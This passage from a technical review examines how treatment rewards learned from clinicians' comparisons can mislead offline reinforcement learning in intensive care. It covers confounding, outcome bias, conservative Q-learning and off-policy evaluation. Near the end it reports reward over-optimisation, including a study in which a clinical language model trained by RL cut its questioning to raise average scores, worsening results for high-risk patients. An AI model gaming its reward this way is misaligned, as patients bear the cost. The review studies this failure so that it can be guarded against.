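Islam tries to make the comparison fair by grouping patients by their risk of shock before treatment. Step 3 compares successes only with failures in the same risk group, but step 5 pairs every success with every failure, regardless of risk. A low-risk patient who stayed stable therefore counts as better treated than a high-risk patient who deteriorated, though the difference in their outcomes may only reflect their prognoses.

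The evaluation covered three datasets with equal numbers of shock and non-shock stays: 3,726 from the Christiana Care hospitals, 5,110 from the Mayo Clinic and 8,188 from MIMIC-III. The table gives the Jaccard score, which measures the overlap between the policy's actions and the doctors'. A score of 1 means they are identical.

| Dataset | CCHAL | THEMES | CCHAL without failures in step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
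| Christiana Care | 0.605 | 0.517 | 0.468 |
| Mayo Clinic | 0.794 | 0.744 | 0.540 |
| MIMIC-III | 0.890 | 0.883 | 0.776 |

Islam concludes from the last column that the failures are essential. But removing any one of the failures, the credit for single decisions or the measure of difference lowers the score by about the same amount, to below that of THEMES, which has none of the three. This is odd, because if each component simply added something useful, CCHAL with two of them should do at least as well as THEMES. The results also depend heavily on the set-up, since THEMES scores 0.744 on the Mayo data here but 0.490 in the dissertation's previous chapter. The Christiana Care training set contained only about 96 high-risk patients who avoided shock.

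All these scores measure agreement with doctors, so they can't show whether patients would do better. In one case from Christiana Care, the policy recommended a first treatment 65 minutes after arrival, seven hours before the doctors began treating the patient. Islam presents this as a prompt response to early warning signs, but it could equally be a false alarm, because nobody knows what treatment at 65 minutes would have done.

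### Letting a stated goal do the judging

In 2021, Xu and colleagues used a rule, rather than records or doctors, to compare two programs' treatment of the same simulated patient. In the cancer simulator, a program receives the tumour size and the toxicity of the treatment so far, and chooses one of four doses each month for six months.

| Method in simulated cancer | Survival | Tumour size plus toxicity |
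|---|---|---|
| Best constant dose | 19.9% | 2.22 |
| Hand-written reward: +1 for survival, −1 for death | 27.0% | 1.16 |
| Same reward, better of two programs | 27.4% | 1.14 |
| Hand-written reward with tuned weights for side effects | 29.0% | 0.66 |
| Reward learned from comparisons, survival goal only | 31.5% | 0.46 |

The lead is 4.6 percentage points over the simplest hand-written reward and 2.5 points over the tuned reward. The 2.5-point lead is about twice the standard error over ten repetitions.

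The learned reward gives the program a number for every monthly dose, while the hand-written one gives nothing until the end. The improvement can't come from better judgement, because the comparisons contain no information beyond who survived, which the +1 and −1 already express. The result therefore supports learning a step-by-step reward but provides no evidence about the value of clinicians' preferences.

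The results depended heavily on how Xu and colleagues handled ties and how strong the second program was. Only about 2,000 of 10,000 pairs had a winner, since both programs treated the same patient and usually got the same result. When they discarded the ties, the model arbitrarily gave one of two tied courses a 75% chance of being preferred, and survival was poor. Counting each tie as half a win for each course raised survival above 30%. The first program also learned less from the comparisons when the second chose doses at random or always gave the same dose.

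In the sepsis simulator, a program decided when to run two-hour operations to filter the patient's blood. It could observe only 8 of the 19 variables that governed the illness. With the learned reward, survival was slightly higher than with a hand-written one, and the program ran 7% or 14% fewer operations, depending on how it used the learned reward. A reward learned with two-hour operations also gave a program a better start when each operation lasted four hours.

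The preference here comes from whoever writes the goal. Writing "survival first, then a smaller tumour" is easier than choosing numerical weights, and in these experiments the learned reward put survival first, whereas weighted sums often sacrificed it. But a rule resolves only the conflicts its author anticipated. When Xu and colleagues made tumour size and peak toxicity separate goals, the policies kept survival high but improved one of these at the expense of the other.

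The rule also works well because both programs start with the same patient, and therefore the same chance of success. But applying "survival beats death" to the records of A and B would favour A's treatment, even if B's doctors had done everything right and A would have recovered anyway.

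## Separating good care from a good prognosis

A comparison between two patients reflects both how well doctors treated them and how ill they were to begin with. These effects are hard to separate because of confounding by indication. Doctors give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients, so those treatments appear mostly in the records of patients who did worse.

Suppose a drug helps everyone who takes it, but doctors give it mainly to severe cases. The two groups in the table are the same size, and each score is a group's chance of a good recovery.

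| Group | Without the drug | With the drug | Share who get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.80 | 0.85 | 20% |
| Severe | 0.30 | 0.40 | 80% |

The average recovery rate is 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.49 for treated patients and 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.70 for untreated patients. The drug seems to lower the chance of recovery by 21 percentage points, although it raises that chance by 5 points in mild cases and 10 in severe ones.

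Pairwise comparisons have the same error. Suppose judges prefer whichever patient recovered and call the pair a tie if both or neither did. If treated patients are paired at random with untreated ones, the judges prefer the untreated patient in 71% of the pairs that aren't ties, and they are right each time about which patient did better.

### How a reward function absorbs the error

If the only feature in the reward is whether the patient received the drug, a Bradley–Terry fit to the pairs with a winner gives the drug a weight of −0.89. A policy trained on that reward withholds the drug from everyone. Recovery then falls from 59.5% under the doctors' current habits to 55%. Giving the drug to everyone would have raised it to 62.5%. Testing the reward on held-out comparisons doesn't expose the mistake, because the new pairs come from the same doctors and the reward again ranks 71% of them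 as the doctors did.

Adding severity as a second feature changes the drug's weight to about +0.4, but only if severity is recorded accurately. Suppose the doctors know how ill each patient is, but one patient in five is recorded in the wrong severity group. The drug then still looks harmful in both groups. Among patients recorded as mild, 62.5% of those treated recover, compared with 77.1% of those untreated. Among patients recorded as severe, 42.6% of those treated recover, compared with 55.0% of those untreated. Tan and colleagues' reward from discharge summaries takes drug doses as inputs, so it is open to this error wherever its 48 measures miss part of a patient's severity.

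A reward that depends only on outcomes has no weight on the drug for confounding to bias. Fitted to the same comparisons, it ranks recovery above no recovery, which is correct for both mild and severe patients. Someone still has to estimate from the records how the drug changes the chance of recovery. Confounding affects that estimate too, but in a familiar form with standard corrections. For example, estimating the drug's effect within each of the two severity groups and averaging the results gives the correct answer of +7.5 points. However, an outcome-only reward can't penalize the treatment itself, such as a needlessly high dose that happened to do no harm.

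### Causal confusion in learned rewards

A drug that stands in for severity is an example of causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that accompanies the cause rather than on the cause itself. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) was the first systematic study of this problem in rewards learned from preferences. The researchers used three simulated robot tasks with a known true reward. They generated both good and bad trajectories by making a well-trained program act at random some of the time. They then labelled pairs of trajectories automatically using the true reward, trained a neural network on 52,326 of these pairs to learn a reward, and trained a new program on the learned reward for a million steps.

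| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards gave these failing policies higher returns than the successful ones, so the failures came from the rewards, not the training. In the feeding task, almost every recorded trajectory approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

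In one variation, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward network, although the labels still depended on it. Success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. A program trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information made the reward harder to learn, not the task. A reward function learned from clinicians' preferences lacks information in the same way when a clinician can see that a patient is frail but the record doesn't include it.

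Removing irrelevant features helped in the reaching task, almost in proportion to the number removed. It did not help in feeding, where the network had learned a relevant feature incorrectly. Label errors made the policies much worse even though accuracy on new pairs stayed high, and some rewards with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. Researchers can see a robot policy fail when the robot spins in a simulator, but they can't test a treatment policy learned from old records this way.

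Later work tries to supply the missing information. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds a short reason to each comparison. In its example, a judge always prefers a robot arm that picks up a large red box to one that picks up a small blue box, so the model can't learn from these choices whether size or colour matters. The method turns the reason "because it picks up the large box" into a direction in the model's internal representation of trajectories. It then trains the model to predict the choice from how the trajectories differ along that direction, and discourages it from using other differences. In simulated robot tasks, this made the reward up to 1.5 times as accurate when the colours changed, and policies performed up to twice as well on new tasks. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward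 Modeling in RLHF* (2026) has a similar aim for language models. It separates the features that should determine the reward from incidental ones such as response length.

Severity is harder to handle than colour or length, because a reward function can't simply leave it out. A first dose of 1,500 ml of fluid may be right for Patient B and wrong for Patient A. The reward for a treatment has to take into account how ill the patient was, but it must not be higher just because the patient arrived less ill.

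### Comparing like with like

Comparing two courses of treatment for the same patient removes the effect of prognosis on the answer. Suppose each return is the sum of a prognosis term and a care term. Patient A has 3.0 for prognosis and 0.5 for care, while patient B has 1.0 and 1.5. The returns are 3.5 and 2.5, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 73% of answers favour A, who received the worse care. If the same patient had received both courses of care, the prognosis terms would cancel and 73% of answers would favour the better care.

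Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe this cancellation for language models, where judges compare two responses to the same prompt. Two of their warnings also apply to hospitals. If the best response depends on the prompt, as the best dose depends on the patient, the prompt's influence no longer cancels and the model has to represent it. If judges choose their own prompts, their tastes become correlated with the cases they see, as in the paper's example of a medical expert who asks about niche topics and also likes jargon. Intensivists who judge only patients from their own unit would create the same problem.

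The nearest substitute with real patients is to pair those who looked alike before treatment. In *Rethinking the Win Ratio*, Even and Josse (2025) use six invented patients to show that this matching matters even when a trial assigns treatment at random. The treatment helps the four men and harms the two women, and half of each sex receive it. Untreated women do best of all and treated women do worst. Comparing every treated patient with every untreated one gives the treatment 4 wins out of 9, so it looks worse than no treatment. Comparing patients only with others of the same sex gives it two wins in three, which is the share of patients it helps. Even and Josse also reanalysed a trial of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, in more than 12,000 patients with brain injuries. The usual comparison of all pairs found no significant effect, but their measure, which compares similar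 patients, did.

Matching has to cover everything that influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and anything that changes how well the treatment works. Fewer patients fit as the match includes more characteristics. A database may not have a second 81-year-old with a perforated bowel and a lactate of 6.0 whose doctors began with little fluid. Matching also can't correct for errors in recorded severity, as the misrecorded groups above show.

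Asking clinicians to imagine the same patient under the other course of treatment avoids the need to find a matching patient, but it relies on their forecasts. In RAND's *Appropriateness of Care*, eight physicians estimated the chance of events such as stroke with and without endarterectomy, an operation that clears a narrowed artery. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how appropriate surgery was in each of 45 situations, then compared the results with the physicians' direct ratings. The two agreed significantly for only two of the eight physicians, and the correlations ranged from 0.45 to −0.38. One reason was that the physicians predicted relatively poor results for seriously ill patients with or without the operation, so prognosis dominated both estimates.

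Hiding the treatment from the judges keeps local custom out of their answers, but it does nothing about confounding by indication if the reward function still takes the treatment as an input. In the drug example, the judges looked only at who recovered, yet the drug received a weight of −0.89 because the treatment was an input to the reward function. Even without that input, the state may reveal the treatment, since a vasopressor changes the blood pressure that both the judges and the model use.

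### When judges know the ending

Two patients can start out identical and receive identical care, and one may still die. Judges who know the outcomes rate the care differently, an error called outcome bias. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested for this bias in 112 anesthesiologists. They took 21 cases in which a patient had been injured under anesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was made permanent and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was made temporary.

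Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, tested the same idea with 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners, and added a group who weren't told how the case ended. The table shows how many rated the care as adequate.

| Case, with the quality of care the researchers intended | Good ending | No ending given | Bad ending |
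|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma (below average) | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 24% | 8% | 5% |

In a fourth case, a headache with excellent care, the outcome made no difference. Knowing the outcome also changed how foreseeable the physicians thought it had been. In the abdominal pain case, those who knew of a bad outcome put its likelihood at 32%, compared with 15% among those who knew no outcome. Years of experience did not reduce the effect of knowing the outcome.

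These are ratings of single cases, but they indicate how much outcome bias could distort comparisons. Suppose judges compare two patients who had the same abdominal pain and the same care, but only one did well, and they prefer a course they find adequate to one they don't. If the two ratings are independent, judges would prefer the course with the good outcome about nine times as often as the other. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these preferences would give the two courses returns that differ by 2.2, even though the care was identical.

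Asking judges to reflect may not stop the outcome from influencing them. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), 62 supervisors graded trainee doctors from 1 to 10 on written cases. In every case the trainee overlooked a second possible diagnosis, and only the final paragraph, which gave the outcome, differed. The average grade was 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25, below the Dutch pass mark of 6, when the missed diagnosis harmed the patient. The scores didn't change when supervisors graded again after writing feedback, even though about 97% of the points in the feedback concerned the trainee's reasoning and not the outcome. This is a problem for Hwang and colleagues' method, because clinicians may cite the care process to explain a preference that came from the outcome.

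The simplest protection is to hide the final outcome from the judges. A panel judging the first twelve hours of A's and B's treatment shouldn't learn that B died on day 9. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because B's falling lactate is also an outcome of the first treatment, and a judge may read it as proof that the first dose was right. In a stricter design, judges see the record only up to each decision and assess that decision before seeing what followed.

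### Judging outcomes and estimating treatment effects separately

Knowledge of the ending is no bias when the question is which ending is better. Clinicians can compare outcomes without assessing anybody's decisions, and a statistician can estimate separately which treatment leads to which outcomes. Parnas, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-based Conditional Treatment Effects and Policy Learning*, build on Even and Josse's work to combine the two parts. Their preference rule, *w*(*y* | *y*′), is a number that expresses how outcome *y* compares with outcome *y*′. In a common version it is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The treatment effect for patients with characteristics *x* is

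$$\text{CPTE}(x) = E\big[\,w(Y_i(1)\mid Y_j(0)) \;\big|\; X_i = X_j = x\,\big]$$

Here $Y_i(1)$ is one patient's outcome with the treatment, and $Y_j(0)$ is a different patient's outcome without it. The two patients have the same characteristics. The name stands for conditional preference treatment effect. When *w* is the chance that clinicians prefer the first outcome, a value above ½ favours treatment. For the drug at the start of this section, the effect is 0.525 in mild patients and 0.55 in severe ones, so both groups should receive it. Pairing treated and untreated patients at random, regardless of severity, would have given 0.395.

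Estimating the effect from hospital records requires three assumptions:

- Each recorded outcome is the one that belongs to the treatment the patient received, and no patient's treatment affects another's outcome.
- The characteristics *x* include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.
- Patients of every kind had some chance of receiving either treatment.

The formula uses two patients because no data can show how the same patient would have fared both with and without treatment. If half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it, the drug may do nothing for anyone, or it may save half of them and harm the other half. A perfect randomised trial would produce the same numbers in both cases. Parnas and colleagues prove that the two-patient measure equals the one-patient measure if *x* contains every factor that could make a treated patient's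 outcome better or worse than an untreated one's. They concede that including every such factor may be impossible, since genes and other unmeasured factors also affect outcomes.

The simplest of their estimators finds the *k* treated and *k* untreated patients most similar to *x*, applies the preference rule to all *k*² pairs and averages the results. Others model the whole distribution of outcomes under each treatment and draw pairs from it. The policy then gives each patient whichever treatment is preferred. In simulations, such policies did better than ones based on average outcomes. That is partly by design, because the researchers scored all policies by the preference rule and, in one set of simulations, chose outcomes for which the treatment with the better average was not the one preferred in most pairs. More usefully, when one patient's two possible outcomes were correlated, the estimated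 value of a policy became unreliable but the policies barely changed.

A rule that records only wins and losses ignores how large each one is. If a treatment brings slight relief in 60% of pairs and death in 40%, the effect is 0.60 and the policy recommends it. Parnas and colleagues also assume the preference rule is known. That suits a trial whose investigators ranked the outcomes in advance, but not a disease with many competing symptoms.

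Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, learn the rule from comparisons instead. Their example is Parkinson's disease, where they compare levodopa with dopamine agonists on 13 outcomes, including tremor, cognition, hallucinations and sleep. A clinician sees two outcome profiles without the treatments that produced them, along with the patient's sex, age group and years since diagnosis. Other facts, such as genetic markers, help to predict how well a treatment works but have no bearing on whether tremor is worse than confusion, so the clinician doesn't see them. The model gives every profile *a* a utility *u*(*a*), and the probability of preferring *a* to *b* is

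$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u(a)-u(b)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution and λ is the amount of noise in the answers. The same probabilities then serve as the preference rule, with no allowance for ties. This preserves some information about strength. If clinicians chose the slight relief over no relief 55% of the time and chose death over survival 2% of the time, the effect of the treatment above would be 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.34, and the policy would reject it. The result depends on λ, however. The more consistent the clinicians are, the closer the rule comes to counting wins and losses.

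The study's main contribution is a way to choose which profiles to compare. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the utility and the uncertainty of that estimate. For each candidate question, it calculates how unpredictable the answer is now and how unpredictable it would be if the treatment effect were known. The difference measures how much the answer would reveal about the treatment effect, and the program asks the question with the largest difference, averaged over the patients who will need treatment. For example, if both drugs affected sleep equally, a question that turned only on sleep could have a very uncertain answer and still reveal nothing about the treatment effect.

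Giordani and colleagues tested this on 2,000 partly simulated patients based on a real Parkinson's cohort, with both possible outcomes known for each. The program could select from 1.37 million pairs of real outcome profiles. A formula replaced the clinician, giving more weight to mental symptoms and less to movement as patients aged. In two of the three scenarios, the agonist improved tremor but harmed cognition, and the harm grew with age and time. The table shows the typical error in the estimated effect after 80 comparisons, in percentage points, converted from the study's squared errors.

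| How the program chose questions | Tiny effect | Mild effect | Strong effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.4 | 10.3 | 15.6 |
| To learn the whole utility function | 3.6 | 9.3 | 13.5 |
| To predict preferences between treated and untreated outcomes | 3.3 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| To learn the treatment effect | 3.6 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

The new method also led to better treatment choices in the mild scenario, with about a third of the next-best method's loss. With 150 comparisons, predicting preferences between treated and untreated outcomes was almost as accurate as the new method, so the new method mainly helps small panels. A small panel could make 80 comparisons, although reading two profiles of 13 symptoms will take longer than comparing two short outcomes.

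No real clinician answered the questions, and the model represents one average clinician, so the test omits the disagreements a panel would have. Like Luckett and colleagues' method, this one covers only a single choice between two treatments. Its uncertainty estimate includes only the preferences and treats the predicted outcomes under each drug as known. If doctors had reserved agonists for patients who were healthier in some way the records omit, those predictions would be wrong, and more comparisons could not correct them.

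## Training a treatment policy on the learned reward and testing it

A fitted reward function scores treatment that has already happened. To turn it into treatment recommendations, researchers score every step in a hospital's records, then use those scores to work out which treatment has the highest expected return in each state. They do this offline, from recorded data alone, because testing a half-trained policy on patients would be unethical.

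### Labelling the records and learning offline

The learned reward function assigns a number to each recorded state and treatment. A database the size of Tan and colleagues', with 25,370 stays of up to 18 four-hour steps, yields up to 456,660 rewards. If the function was learned from a panel's 400 answers, nearly all of those rewards are extrapolations to patients whom no clinician judged.

Q-learning then estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the value of giving treatment *a* in state *s*, by repeatedly moving each estimate towards the step's reward plus the discounted value of the treatment with the highest estimated value in the next state. When the data are thin, estimates for rare treatments are noisy, and choosing the highest tends to select one that is too high. Offline learning can't correct this error by trying the treatment and observing the result.

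In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician, a well-known 2018 program for treating sepsis, and found a clear case of a recommendation based on too few patients. In one state, where patients were nearly normal apart from a slightly raised white-cell count, doctors most often gave 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor. Of the patients who got this treatment, 148 survived and 13 died. The program recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor because all six patients who received that combination survived. But if the aggressive treatment made no difference to survival, all six would still survive 60% of the time.

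Conservative Q-learning penalises high estimates for treatments that the records rarely contain. A common version minimises

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{mean}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\max_{b}Q(s',b)\big)^2\Big] + \lambda\operatorname{mean}\Big[\ln\sum_{b}e^{Q(s,b)} - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

where the means run over recorded steps and *b* runs over all possible treatments. The first term fits the values to the rewards. The second lowers the values of all treatments, especially those with high estimates, and raises the value of the treatment the doctor gave. For a common treatment, the two effects roughly cancel. A rare one is mostly lowered.

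Suppose survival is worth 1 and death −1, and the two treatments above are the only options. The average outcome is 1.00 for the aggressive treatment and 0.84 for the usual one. With λ = 0.01, the fitted values are 0.87 and 0.84, so the program still recommends the aggressive treatment. With λ = 0.02, they are 0.75 and 0.85, so it recommends the usual one.

λ is harder to choose when the reward is learned from comparisons, because comparisons don't determine the reward's scale. A λ that works for one fitted reward can be much too weak for another. The penalty also doesn't correct for the reward overrating a common treatment.

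### How time steps can reverse cause and effect

Most studies divide the records into equal time steps before training, as in the table for Patients A and B. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare and found that 43 did this. The usual procedure treats the measurements in one window as coming before the treatments in the next. If a patient's glucose is high at 8:10 and a nurse raises the insulin rate at 8:24, both events fall into the same window, and the high glucose looks like a result of the extra insulin. In real intensive-care records, this reversal affected more than 70% of such pairs.

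Frost and colleagues measured the harm from long time steps in a diabetes simulator with 30 virtual patients. They trained three kinds of program, including conservative Q-learning, on decisions made at irregular intervals of ten minutes to two hours. After training on four-hour steps, every program did worse than the simulated clinician who had generated the data. The two Q-learning methods did much better than that clinician when they used the original timings and discounted later rewards by the actual time elapsed. The simulator tracks only a few measurements and its decision times are random, so long steps may do less harm with real sepsis data. They remain common in practice. For example, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined conservative Q-learning with 24-hour steps in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*.

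### When comparisons of whole trajectories are enough

A comparison covers a whole trajectory, but the policy has to choose a treatment at every step. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out how much this costs. They first assume that each recorded trajectory has one noisy score whose average is the true return. The number of trajectories that their algorithm needs then grows as

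$$n \propto \frac{H^4\,C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. *H* is the number of steps, ε is the acceptable shortfall in return, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. *C* measures how well the records cover the best policy. It is the largest ratio between how often that policy would reach a state and give a certain treatment there, and how often the recorded doctors did. A proof that no algorithm can need fewer in the worst case gives the same dependence on *H* and ε. Having one score per trajectory instead of one reward per step costs an extra factor of *H*.

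Pairwise preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model give the same growth, up to constants that depend on the preference model, so comparisons are enough in principle. But *C* can be very large. In Ji and colleagues' example, doctors gave the aggressive treatment 6 of the 632 times the state occurred. If it were the best treatment, and the best policy reached that state as often as the doctors' patients did, *C* would be at least 105.

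Shorter time steps also increase the bound. If the acceptable shortfall is a fixed share of the highest possible return, going from 18 four-hour steps to 72 hourly ones multiplies it by 16. This is a reason to keep the real decision times, as Frost and colleagues did, rather than cut the record into smaller pieces.

The result requires the return to be a sum of the step rewards. Ren and Xie prove that learning can become infeasible if a trajectory succeeds only when every step succeeds, because the outcome doesn't show which step failed. The number of trajectories needed can then grow as 2^*H*, which is 262,144 for 18 steps. Clinicians who judge a course of treatment by whether it contained a serious mistake may be using a rule of this kind. Other ways of combining the steps remain learnable if different step rewards lead to sufficiently different overall results.

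These bounds count labelled trajectories, but a hospital has few comparisons and many unlabelled records. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses the unlabelled records first. One network turns each state and treatment into a list of numbers, and another learns which states and treatments tend to follow. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, so the comparisons only have to determine the weights, usually a few hundred. Finding the weights is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck at a false optimum. A second stage also adjusts the networks to fit the comparisons better.

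In simulated walking, navigation and robot-hand tasks, this method matched or beat existing ones with far fewer labels. Medical records would be a harder test because they cover only what doctors chose to do. Even a few hundred weights are a lot to learn from a panel that answers 400 questions.

### Pushing too hard on an imperfect reward

A policy trained on a learned reward tends to favour treatments whose reward is overestimated, a problem researchers call over-optimisation. Suppose 25 treatments are equally good, but the fitted reward misjudges each by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The treatment with the highest fitted reward will be overestimated by 1.97 on average. The errors average zero over all treatments, but choosing the maximum selects a treatment with a large positive error.

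Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large reward model stood in for the human judge and labelled comparisons, on which they trained smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When they generated *n* answers and kept the one with the highest score, the true score followed

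$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's. If α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5 and is back to zero at *d* = 10. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A linear reward on a handful of clinical measures needs fewer, but a neural network trained on a panel's few hundred answers would be in a similar position.

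Yang and colleagues found a related problem in two simulated walking tasks. Rewards fitted with the Bradley–Terry model clustered near the middle of the range, so they differed too little between the best and worst states. Policies trained on these rewards earned much lower true returns than policies trained on the true reward.

Even an exact scoring rule can lead to bad behavior if it covers only the final result. In November 2026, Murphy and Saenz tested this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, using a small medical language model and simulated patients. The model could ask about one finding at a time before choosing an action, and its score was the value of that action minus 0.03 for each question. In one task, it had to decide whether to renew a prescription. The researchers first trained the model on examples of careful questioning and then applied reinforcement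 learning.

| Model | Average score | Score in high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| Trained on examples | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Then rewarded for the final score | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| Then also rewarded for informative questions | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

Reinforcement learning raised the average by making the model ask fewer questions, which worsened results for high-risk patients. Only 7 of the 60 test cases were high-risk, and each row comes from one training run, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. In a second task, on emergency diagnosis, rewarding informative questions did help. The share of moderate-risk cases with at least one near-optimal attempt out of 12 rose from 38% to 67%. But when Murphy and Saenz set that extra reward too high in a third task, on anticoagulant dosing, the model asked too many questions.

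The damage in these experiments came from averaging, because rare patients hardly affect the mean. The scoring rule itself contained no errors for the model to exploit. A reward learned from clinicians has the same weakness and also contains errors. Researchers can limit both problems by keeping the policy close to what doctors do, and by asking the panel to compare the policy's simulated trajectories and refitting the reward with the answers.

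### Testing the reward

The basic test is whether the reward predicts comparisons it was not fitted to. The test pairs should contain only new patients, because the model may have memorized which of the earlier ones did well. There should also be many pairs, since an accuracy of 75% on 40 pairs has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. If clinicians give the wrong answer on 8% of pairs, as the retinopathy experts' reversals suggested, even a perfect reward will match only 92% of their answers.

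*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares an expert's ranking of trajectories with the ranking under a candidate reward. Its user study tested whether the coefficient helped designers choose between pairs of reward functions. Computing the coefficient takes little compute because it doesn't require training a policy.

High accuracy on new pairs isn't enough, since Tien and colleagues' robots failed despite it. The reward also needs testing on new judges and on another hospital's patients. If accuracy drops with new judges, the reward reflects the panel's habits. A drop at another hospital may also mean that the staff there treat or record patients differently, so clinicians should compare some of that hospital's trajectories too.

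As a control, Tan and colleagues shuffled the labels and refit the reward, which should bring accuracy on real comparisons down to about 50%. For a reward that may only measure survival, a stricter version shuffles labels only among pairs in which both patients survived. If accuracy on those pairs hardly changes, their labels added little to what the reward learned from the other pairs. Another control is a model that predicts the answers from each patient's condition at hour 0. If it does as well as the reward, the reward may be measuring prognosis.

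Clinicians should also read the trajectories with the highest and lowest returns. They will learn more if these patients were about equally ill at the start. Otherwise the trajectories with the highest returns will be mild cases and those with the lowest will be dying patients, and this ranking will look sensible even if the reward ignores treatment.

*medR* proposes three numerical criteria for choosing among reward functions before training a policy. In that study, language models wrote the candidate functions as computer code. Each criterion is a correlation with a trajectory's total reward:

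- Survival: the total should rise with a score that adds 1 for survival to the share of steps at which SOFA stays close to its starting value.
- Confidence: the total should fall as the measurements behind it get older.
- Competence: the total should rise when the patient's measurements move towards normal with low doses.

The method keeps the candidates that no other candidate beats on all three criteria, then picks the one closest to an ideal score on each.

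The confidence criterion is a useful addition, because a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago is weak evidence that a patient is stable. The formula for the survival criterion is flawed, because a patient whose SOFA score falls from 12 to 9, like Patient B, moves away from the starting value and so gets less credit than one who stays at 12. The competence criterion repeats assumptions built into the candidates, which already reward movement towards normal and penalise doses. A high score is a useful check that the code does what the designers intended, but clinicians might still disagree with the intention.

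### Estimating a policy's value from old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would have performed, using patients whom doctors treated in their own way. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, describe the main methods. Importance sampling gives each recorded trajectory the weight

$$\omega = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

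If the new policy would give the recorded treatment with probability 0.8 at each of three steps, and doctors gave it with probability 0.4, the trajectory's weight is (0.8/0.4)³ = 8. The weighted average of the returns estimates the new policy's value. This estimate is correct on average if the probabilities are right and the state includes everything that influenced both treatment and outcome.

But the weights multiply across steps, so a patient with the same ratio at each of 18 steps has a weight of 262,144 and can determine the whole result. If the new policy recommends only one treatment at each step, a patient who got anything else at any step has a weight of zero. If doctors have an independent 80% chance of matching the policy at each step, about 457 of 25,370 stays will match at all 18 steps. With a 50% chance, the expected number is 0.1.

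Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, which reduces the estimate's variance but introduces some bias. Doubly robust methods start from a model's prediction of the return and use the weights only to correct its errors, so the variance is lower if the model is good. Fitted Q-evaluation learns *Q* values for the new policy from the recorded steps, without using the weights, and takes the value at the start of each stay.

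Fitted Q-evaluation depends on data that describe events correctly. In Frost and colleagues' diabetes simulator, it was fairly accurate with the original timings, but with two-hour or four-hour steps it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the programs achieved. The evaluation had the same error as the training because both used the same distorted data. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) blame the lack of a standard procedure for many overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations in this field (*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*).

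### Which reward should do the scoring?

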